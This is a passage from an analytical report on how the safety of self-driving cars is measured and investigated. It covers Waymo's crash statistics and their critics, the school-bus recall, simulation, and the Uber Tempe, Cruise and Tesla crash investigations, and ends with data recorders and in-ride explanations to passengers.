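| Crash that injures anyone | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash that seriously injures or kills | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Involvement in a fatal crash, city streets | 0.022 | 136 million |
| Death, all US roads | 0.011 | 272 million |

The last two rows differ partly because they count different things. If two cars collide and one person dies, the crash counts as one death in the national rate but as a fatal crash for each car in the other row.

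A low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers have 5.6 times as many. Waymo would have the same advantage in fatal crashes if its injury crashes were as likely to be fatal as human drivers' are, but the advantage would disappear if they were 5.6 times as likely to be fatal. That seems improbable, particularly because serious injuries have fallen even more than minor ones, but only data from more miles of driving can rule it out.

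### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The counts below are Waymo's or are calculated from its percentages. The 95% intervals are calculated from those counts and assume the human estimate is exact.

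| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% (84 to 97) |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% (74 to 94) |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36 to 58) |

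Chance can't explain reductions this large, but a poor benchmark could exaggerate them. Waymo's staff designed the comparison and published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. They give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most, and they raise the injury-crash count for human drivers because drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare.

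Teoh and colleagues instead read companies' accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had (95% interval, 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The two injury results are both about 80%, although their benchmarks are very different. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. IIHS used a wider urban area and didn't add unreported human crashes, but it removed Waymo crashes that people wouldn't have reported. Results from such different methods probably wouldn't agree this closely by chance.

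The agreement is weaker in some cities. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests this figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on only two crashes.

Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did (interval 63% to 98%). Other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often, but the interval for that estimate includes no difference. IIHS had too few crashes with pedestrians (one) and cyclists (three) to draw conclusions, so the large reductions for those groups in the table depend on Waymo's own analysis.

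Insurance claims provide a measure of safety that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re led the comparison, but Waymo collaborated on it.

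### The critics and the replies

Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) collected the main objections in January. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he hadn't seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argued the opposite. The IIHS study came out six months later and answers much of Liu's complaint, though it still relied on mileage figures from Waymo and the companies' own crash accounts.

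Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated that this is one fatal crash per 64 million miles. The average for American drivers is one per about 80 million miles, which makes Waymo look worse.

This comparison has the counting problem described above, because it sets involvement in fatal crashes against a national death rate. By the IIHS counts, human drivers on similar streets would have been in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, which is slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Waymo's head of safety research accepts that the company has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At the 2025 rate, human drivers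 would kill about 22 people over that distance.

Waymo instead groups deaths with serious injuries. That gives more data, but its three crashes in this category may include both fatal ones.

Koopman also points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers, so some of the fall in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at driverless crashes from several companies that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Counting only occupied self-driving cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

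Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injuries did. The pedestrian and cyclist figures also support Waymo, because an empty car can hurt a person on the street as badly as an occupied one.

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, objects that Waymo's statistics don't show how much help the cars get from remote staff. Waymo says an outside auditor found that its remote assistance meets industry best practice, but that finding doesn't show how often the staff prevent a crash. The crash record therefore reflects both the cars and their current level of remote support, and might not hold if each employee supported many more cars.

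### Fleets without a crash rate

Researchers can't calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. US companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper there wasn't enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis to draw conclusions. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing the companies' safety claims.

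Jang compared types of crash because mileage data were missing. Among rear-end crashes that met the same severity test, self-driving cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often. Leaving out the dominant operator gave a similar ratio, but with a very wide interval (0 to 0.45). This method can't show whether a fleet is safe, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix of crash types.

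Proving safety from results also depends on how companies describe their crashes. Jang used an AI model to read the crash reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of them from the text. Human readers may do better, but they have to work from the same accounts.

IIHS wants companies to report mileage by month, by place, and by whether a human was supervising. Companies could easily meet that requirement, and without the mileage data a regulator can't judge a company by its results.

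### New software and new streets

Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that it tests each release before using it, and that dividing the data by version would leave too few miles in each group.

If an update reset a car's safety record, the time needed to rebuild it would depend on the type of crash. Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. Over that weekly distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, would have fewer than three. So if every car got an update on the same day, a week would normally be enough to show whether the cars still had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Confirming the same for serious injuries would take about four weeks without a serious-injury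 crash. For deaths, it would take about 35 weeks without a fatal crash, and by then there would probably be another update.

New cities raise a similar problem. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo hasn't yet launched, and Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities in its data gets appreciable snow. Its first million miles in a snowy city would be enough to detect a high injury rate. But human drivers would average only about 0.2 crashes that kill or seriously injure someone over that distance, so if Waymo had none, that would prove little about its risk of such crashes.

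Ordinary events can create unfamiliar conditions for self-driving cars. When a power cut turned off San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked major junctions. A company can log millions of safe miles in a city, with almost none of them driven while the traffic lights are out.

### The school buses

Averages can also hide a recurring fault. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road.

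In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped school bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA that it had installed a software fix on every affected car by 17 November. On 10 December it filed a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026).

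The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency reported that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix.

The fix may still have helped. NHTSA's public filing doesn't give the total, and the fleet was driving many more miles, so violations per mile could have fallen while the count rose. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. That is mildly encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if someone notices the violation.

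According to Waymo's recall filing, nobody reported a collision (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*). So a fault serious enough to prompt a recall added nothing to the crash statistics.

A hypothetical example shows how easily such a fault can go undetected. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles. If its cars illegally pass 2% of the buses, they commit eight violations a week. If one violation in 1,000 injures a child, the fault adds 0.008 injury crashes a week to the two or three the fleet already has. The injury rate would rise by about 0.3%, too little for anyone to notice.

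A test aimed at the fault would find it quickly. The rule of 3/n works for tests as well as miles, so 150 approaches to a stopped bus without a violation would show that the failure rate was below 2%, and 3,000 would show that it was below one in 1,000. But somebody has to think of testing school buses first, and an average crash rate gives them no reason to.

### What simulation adds

Simulation makes 3,000 approaches affordable. It also lets developers estimate risk one type of scene at a time:

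crashes per million miles = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ,

where fᵢ is how many times the car meets scene i in a million miles, and pᵢ is the chance that it crashes there. Road data supply f and simulation supplies p.

Suppose a car meets a pedestrian behind a van 100 times per million miles, and the developer wants to show that it hits fewer than one in 1,000. The car would have to drive 30 million miles to meet 3,000 such pedestrians on the road, while simulating 3,000 encounters might take an afternoon.

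The method can fail because a scene missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which self-driving cars crash or need a human to take over are routine for people. This makes it difficult to write the list by thinking about what human drivers find hard.

Running more simulations reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct an error in the simulator. Suppose the simulated car always stops half a metre short of a pedestrian, but the real car needs 0.7 metres more to stop. The simulated car would stop safely in all of a million runs, and the real car would still hit the person.

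An assessor can look for such mistakes by picking some scenes, having the developer predict the results, and then running the scenes on a track. The prediction should cover the whole spread of stopping distances, because the average may be right while the worst stops are much longer than predicted. The assessor should also compare the error with the safety margin, since an error of 0.7 metres hardly matters if the car stops with five metres to spare.

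Test tracks can't reproduce ordinary traffic, so the behaviour of simulated road users needs a separate check. Before a software update, the developer could use the simulator to predict the fleet's rate of common crashes, then compare the prediction with the actual rate afterwards. Waymo similarly uses its crash statistics after release to check the methods it used to approve the software. A good match on minor crashes would be evidence that the simulator is accurate for those crashes, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for the rare scenes in which people die.

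To study deaths directly, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids fatal mistakes people make, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes only a machine would make, because every crash in the sample began with a human driver.

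*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for assessing how self-driving cars behave. Liu would like outsiders to run designed experiments that control factors such as weather and road conditions. These independent tests would be particularly valuable for assessing companies that don't publish their mileage.

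### Near misses as an early warning

Regulators can also count events that happen more often than crashes, such as near-crashes. The American study of human drivers that the European Commission used recorded nearly four near-crashes for every crash. The margin of error on a count of k events is roughly 2/√k as a fraction of the count, so four times as many events cut it in half. Regulators could estimate a fleet's crash rate to within about 40% from 25 crashes, and its near-crash rate to within about 20% from 100 near-crashes.

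The Commission's score of 0.883 for the gap to the vehicle ahead means that this measure rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time.

A measure with this score is still far from predicting individual crashes. A warning threshold might catch 80% of the moments that lead to a crash and wrongly flag 20% of ordinary ones. If one moment in 10,000 leads to a crash, only about one warning in 2,500 would precede one. The measure is more useful for tracking trends, since a sudden rise in short gaps after an update gives engineers a reason to investigate before anyone is hurt.

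Even the trend could mislead, because a robotaxi that reacts faster than the drivers in that study could follow other cars more closely at the same risk. To use near misses as evidence of safety, a regulator would need data on how often they turn into crashes for self-driving cars. The school bus violations are a reason to count broken traffic laws too, since a car can drive smoothly past a stopped bus without coming near anyone.

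### Whether understanding the model would save testing

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that people know nothing about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's mailing-list post, argues that this is unrealistic because nobody would build such a car without taking precautions. The post considers how much the mileage adds to the confidence people already had, and knowledge of the model could contribute to that prior confidence.

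Suppose a car is either good, with a tenth of the human death rate, or bad, with twice the human rate. If an assessor thinks the two are equally likely, the car must drive about 141 million miles without a death before the assessor can be 95% sure that it's good. An assessor who starts out 90% sure needs only about 36 million. Good prior evidence would reduce the required driving by about three quarters, but an assessor who starts out 90% sure for bad reasons would approve a dangerous car sooner.

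Knowing how a system works could also reduce the number of scenes to test. The earlier coverage example had 36 combinations of walking speed, light and parked vehicle. If the planner receives only the pedestrian's position and speed, light can affect it only through perception. The developer might then test perception in the 12 combinations of light and vehicle, and the planner at three walking speeds, for 15 tests instead of 36. This works only if walking speed doesn't affect how well the car detects people, and if the planner's tests include the errors that perception makes. In an end-to-end model, these factors could interact to affect the car's path, so the developer would have to test all 36 combinations.

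Nobody appears to have shown that interpretability reduces the testing a real self-driving car needs. The mailing-list post is about confidence from any source and doesn't discuss interpretable models. A developer could also gain prior confidence without an interpretable model, for example by thoroughly testing an independent emergency brake. To show that interpretability reduces testing, researchers would have to use it to predict where a car fails, test only there, and then run the full set of tests to see what they missed.

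## What crash investigators need

Crash rates can show that a fleet has a problem, but after a death, investigators have to work out what went wrong in one car over a few seconds. They might need a model whose reasoning people can follow, or only good records of what the model did.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the best-documented test of this. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A test operator was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

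### Tempe, second by second

The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour when its radar first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Kept its speed |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Kept its speed |
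| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between stationary and along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Kept its speed |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Registered an emergency but held back braking |
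| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator took the wheel at 63 km/h |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. So although she was walking across the road the whole time, the software never predicted that she would cross. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

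Another design choice delayed the braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software waited one second for the operator to take over. After that, it braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.

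The operator had spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

Removing the one-second wait alone would have changed little, even though it looks like the obvious technical fault. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the woman within Uber's braking limits, so the software would have gone straight to the alarm and the gradual slowdown. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if Uber had also allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash, the car would still have hit her at more than 50 kilometres an hour, because the braking would have built up so slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 35. Keeping the record of her movements could have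 made a much bigger difference, since the car might have started braking seconds earlier.

### Which findings needed readable outputs

| Finding | Evidence | Did it need readable intermediate outputs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact | Detection log | Yes |
| The software kept reclassifying her and predicted the wrong path | Log of classifications and paths, plus Uber's account of the design | Yes |
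| The software held back braking | Planning log, plus Uber's account of the design | Yes |
| The operator was looking down | Camera facing into the car | No |
| Volvo's own emergency brake, which Uber had switched off, might have prevented the crash | Volvo's simulation | No |
| Uber managed safety poorly | Company records | No |

The detection log was particularly important because it shows that the car detected the woman in time and that the problem was what the software did with the detections. Someone with only the forward camera's video might have concluded that the car couldn't have detected her in time, because she becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact.

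None of this required an interpretable model in Rudin's sense. The timeline doesn't show why the software classified the woman as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another, but the NTSB could still identify the dangerous part of the design, which was that the software discarded her tracking history when it changed her label.

The investigators depended heavily on Uber, which supplied the data and a playback of the sensor recordings. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group that examined the software included Uber's chief of staff for self-driving. The NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's motion with data from separate recorders that Volvo had built in, and the two agreed. But Volvo's recorders couldn't confirm the software's classifications, because only Uber's system had logged them.

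### Cruise: good logs and a false report

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove on, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted.

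Exponent traced the dragging to two errors. The software had an inaccurate position for the woman, so it classified the impact as a side collision. The car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on to find a place to stop. One of its cameras showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault.

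Exponent calls the collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but by its own account, correcting either one would probably have kept the car in place.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent doubted it, even if the software had reacted to the first collision. Koopman, in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that the car had several ways to avoid the impact. Exponent's own figures give Koopman some support, because they indicate that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, and the other driver hit the woman 2.9 seconds before contact. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement because of the redactions Cruise made to protect confidential business information.

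Cruise's failure was in what it disclosed after the crash. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, and the contract staff who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known almost immediately, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). In meetings with officials that day, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise instead played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself", but internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly.

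Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the full video that day. But its written reports one day and ten days after the crash left out the dragging, even though they had to describe what happened after the crash. Cruise first included the dragging in a written report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, as the legal scholar Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, and it didn't interview the regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False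 Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

| Authority | Penalty |
| --- | --- |
| California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000, with a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

The Commission fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). All of Cruise's fines together came to about $2.1 million, but losing its permits probably hurt the company much more.

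The consent order also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage by postcode, important software updates and known traffic violations. An interpretable model would not have prevented the false report, because Cruise's staff already knew what the car had done.

### What investigators could establish about Tesla's crashes

Many recent cases involve Tesla's driver-assistance systems, so investigators have to establish what both the driver and the software did. Data from a pedal sensor is sometimes enough to do this. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this overrode Full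 Self-Driving.

NHTSA's inquiry into how FSD (Supervised) performs in poor visibility, such as glare, fog and dust, is harder. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the last stage before a possible recall. NHTSA wants to know whether the system can detect that its cameras are impaired and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". The inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining six more, according to Electrek.

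The agency has already found that in several of these crashes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path", according to Just Auto. That is a failure of perception, so the investigators presumably had some record of the objects FSD detected, although Tesla describes the system as a single network.

It is less clear whether Tesla has fixed the problem. The company's own analysis indicated that a software update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it at the time. NHTSA didn't know which cars had received the update (Bonifield, 2026, *Tesla full self driving nhtsa probe march 2026*). Investigators can't judge a fix without knowing each car's software version, which is much simpler information than an explanation of a neural network.

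In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more information. The 24 requests cover records related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and the document may show what its engineers knew about the limits of using only cameras. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned a red warning yellow and removed its sound. Investigators would need company documents and test results to answer these questions even if the network were perfectly readable.

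People outside NHTSA have less information. In its report on a car that crossed a median and killed a man, Tesla confirms that driver assistance was engaged but redacts the details (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Tesla also redacted the reasons two cars had stopped in live traffic lanes before fatal crashes (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). In November, Hill and Parkinson used similarly redacted records to identify further deaths (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

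A crash report that lists the driving system as "engaged" is weak evidence of what caused the crash. Under NHTSA's reporting order, "engaged" means only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The driver could have switched it off or overridden it before impact.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

A bereaved family that sues can't rely on the NTSB's reports, because federal law bars their use in lawsuits for damages. The family needs its own access to the car's data, which can be hard to get, as *Benavides v. Tesla* shows.

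In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator.

Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a package of data that included camera video. During the lawsuit, Tesla said it couldn't find this data. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered information from the car's computer showing that the package had existed, and Tesla then found a copy on its own servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence, while Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

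The recovered data helped the plaintiffs argue that the software had detected the obstacles ahead but hadn't warned the driver. Jurors still had to decide how to divide the blame between Tesla and the driver, who had been looking for a phone. In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

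As in Tempe, a record of what the software had detected was valuable to people who had no way to interpret the model. But the plaintiffs got the record only because an expert could prove it had once been in the car.

### What the recorder should keep

Most modern cars carry an event data recorder. When it senses a crash, it saves a few seconds of data, typically including speed, braking, accelerator position and whether the airbags went off. In the Tempe crash, the Volvo's built-in recorders covered 8 to 15 seconds.

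A DSSAD keeps a running log, even if there is no crash, to show whether the ADS or a person was driving and what the system did. UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for some Level 3 cars, requires an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or has a severe failure, among other events. The log must have room for at least 2,500 entries, which the rule equates to six months of use. The EU applies the same approach to driverless cars, with a list of 17 events.

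The NTSB would have learned from such a log that the ADS was driving in Tempe and sounded an alarm. The log would have left out the changing classifications. Its time stamps need to be accurate only to within a second, so it also couldn't have reliably shown that the software delayed braking for exactly one second.

In early 2026, countries were still negotiating what the new UN rules should require. Experts had circulated draft text the previous July, in *Provisions and annex proposals for DSSAD in the ADS regulations* (2025) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29. On 4 February, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed amendments on "detected objects" and the precision of the data, according to UNECE's *DSSAD* (2026).

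The Tempe crash is a strong argument for recording the objects a car detects, and these records take little storage. Suppose a car tracks 100 objects and records the type, position, speed and predicted path of each one ten times a second. If each record takes 100 bytes, thirty seconds of driving takes 3 megabytes, about as much as one photo.

A better objection is that the rule would suit some designs more than others. The developer of an end-to-end model could add an object list just to comply, even if the planned path barely depended on it. Li and colleagues found this kind of weak dependence when they gave the end-to-end model VAD blank images. An investigator who trusted the list might then blame perception for a fault elsewhere.

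An object list also omits anything the software never detected. In the Cruise crash, the list would have shown little trace of the woman's legs, though they were plainly visible on camera. Investigators therefore also need the raw sensor data, which takes far more storage.

### Replaying a crash with one thing changed

With the sensor data, investigators can run the car's software on the same crash again. For the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, a replay could go like this:

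1. Load the exact software version, map and settings that the car was using.
2. Run the recording unchanged, and check that the software produces the path the car actually planned.
3. Erase the pedestrian, then the brake lights of the car in front, then both, and run the software again each time.

This works on an end-to-end model because nobody has to interpret the network's internals. It also measures the effect of a deliberate change, which is the kind of evidence the NVIDIA team favours in its criteria for incident investigation.

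According to Yaacov and colleagues, an investigator can use such tests to reproduce a crash, by finding the smallest set of objects that can cause it without the others, or to prevent it, by finding the smallest set whose removal stops it. The two sets can differ. In their simulated crash, removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents the collision, although those two can't cause it by themselves. Their method requires a simulator but no access to the inside of the model. Testing every combination of objects is impractical, since a street with 20 objects has more than a million, so they use an approximation.

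The other steps are useless without step 2, though it is easy to skip. Small differences in timing or computer hardware might change a network's output, and Japan has warned WP.29 that the behaviour of end-to-end models may be hard to reproduce. If replaying the unchanged recording produces a different path each time, investigators can compare only averages over many runs.

The recording also has to be long enough. Tesla's network, as Elluswamy described it, could use 30 seconds of history. To replay its decision five seconds before a crash, investigators would need 35 seconds of data, but California requires companies to save only 30.

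After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before, early enough for a gentle stop at the car's speed. But Uber made the common mistake of testing many software changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. The NTSB also had to rely on Uber's report, because Uber ran the test.

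A plain replay is reliable only until the software acts differently from how it did in the recording. If the new version brakes four seconds early, the rest of the recording shows the street from places the car would no longer have been. Investigators then need a simulator, which relies on its own assumptions. In Volvo's simulation, a car with its emergency brake avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real brake might have done worse.

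Replay can't show why a network learned to respond as it did. For that, investigators would need the training data and perhaps tools for looking inside the model. But for most of investigators' questions, a working copy of the software would be more useful than an interpretable design. A law could require developers to keep a runnable copy of every released version and to let investigators choose and watch the tests.

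## What passengers and the public need to be told

Investigators can demand a car's recordings, and some can have its software rerun. Passengers have only what the car displays or announces during the ride, and the rest of the public depends on what companies and authorities publish. A passenger may want to know why the car just braked, while someone deciding whether to support a robotaxi service in their city needs evidence about the whole fleet.

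### Explaining the car's actions during a ride

The wording of a message can change how people drive. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with an automatic braking function. Just before the car braked, it told some drivers the action ("The car is braking"), some the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), some both and some neither. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason liked it and drove better. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

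The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people simulated rides in an automated car. People trusted the car more when it explained an action before taking it, but the explanations made no difference to their anxiety or mental workload.

In an emergency, a car has no time to explain before it acts. Saying "Slowing for a pedestrian" takes about a second and a half, and by then the car in the safety-case example would already have braked from 50 kilometres an hour to about 15. It could give advance notice only of the gentler slowing beside the parked van.

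Passengers may not need to be told the reasons for a car's behaviour. In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim, Yeo and colleagues tested mixed-reality displays with passengers in real vehicles. Showing passengers what the car had detected, even without giving causes for its behaviour, improved their trust, sense of safety and awareness of the traffic, and did not add to their mental load. Any car with readable perception outputs could offer such a display, whatever kind of model plans its path.

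More detailed explanations can backfire if the car makes mistakes. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) compared vague and specific explanations in an immersive simulator with 39 participants. If the car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, for example, passengers can detect the error when the explanation mentions a cyclist, but not when it mentions only an obstacle. Passengers felt safer with specific explanations when the car's perception made few errors, but became more anxious when the explanations exposed many. In 2023, the same group had reported that specific explanations, but not vague ones, affected passengers' wish to take control.

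Wrong explanations can also damage trust in a car that drives well. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 232 people in simulated drives. When the explanations contained errors, people were less comfortable relying on the car and wanted more control themselves. They also rated its driving ability lower, even though it had driven the same way. The effect was stronger when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous.

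### Higher trust and more accurate trust

Higher trust is good only if the car deserves it. If one car often fails to notice pedestrians and another rarely does, passengers should trust the first car less.

| What passengers hear | Trust in the good car | Trust in the faulty car | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| A soothing explanation | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| An informative explanation | 75 | 30 | 45 |

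The soothing explanation raises passengers' trust in both cars by 20 points but doesn't help them tell the cars apart. The informative explanation makes their trust more accurate.

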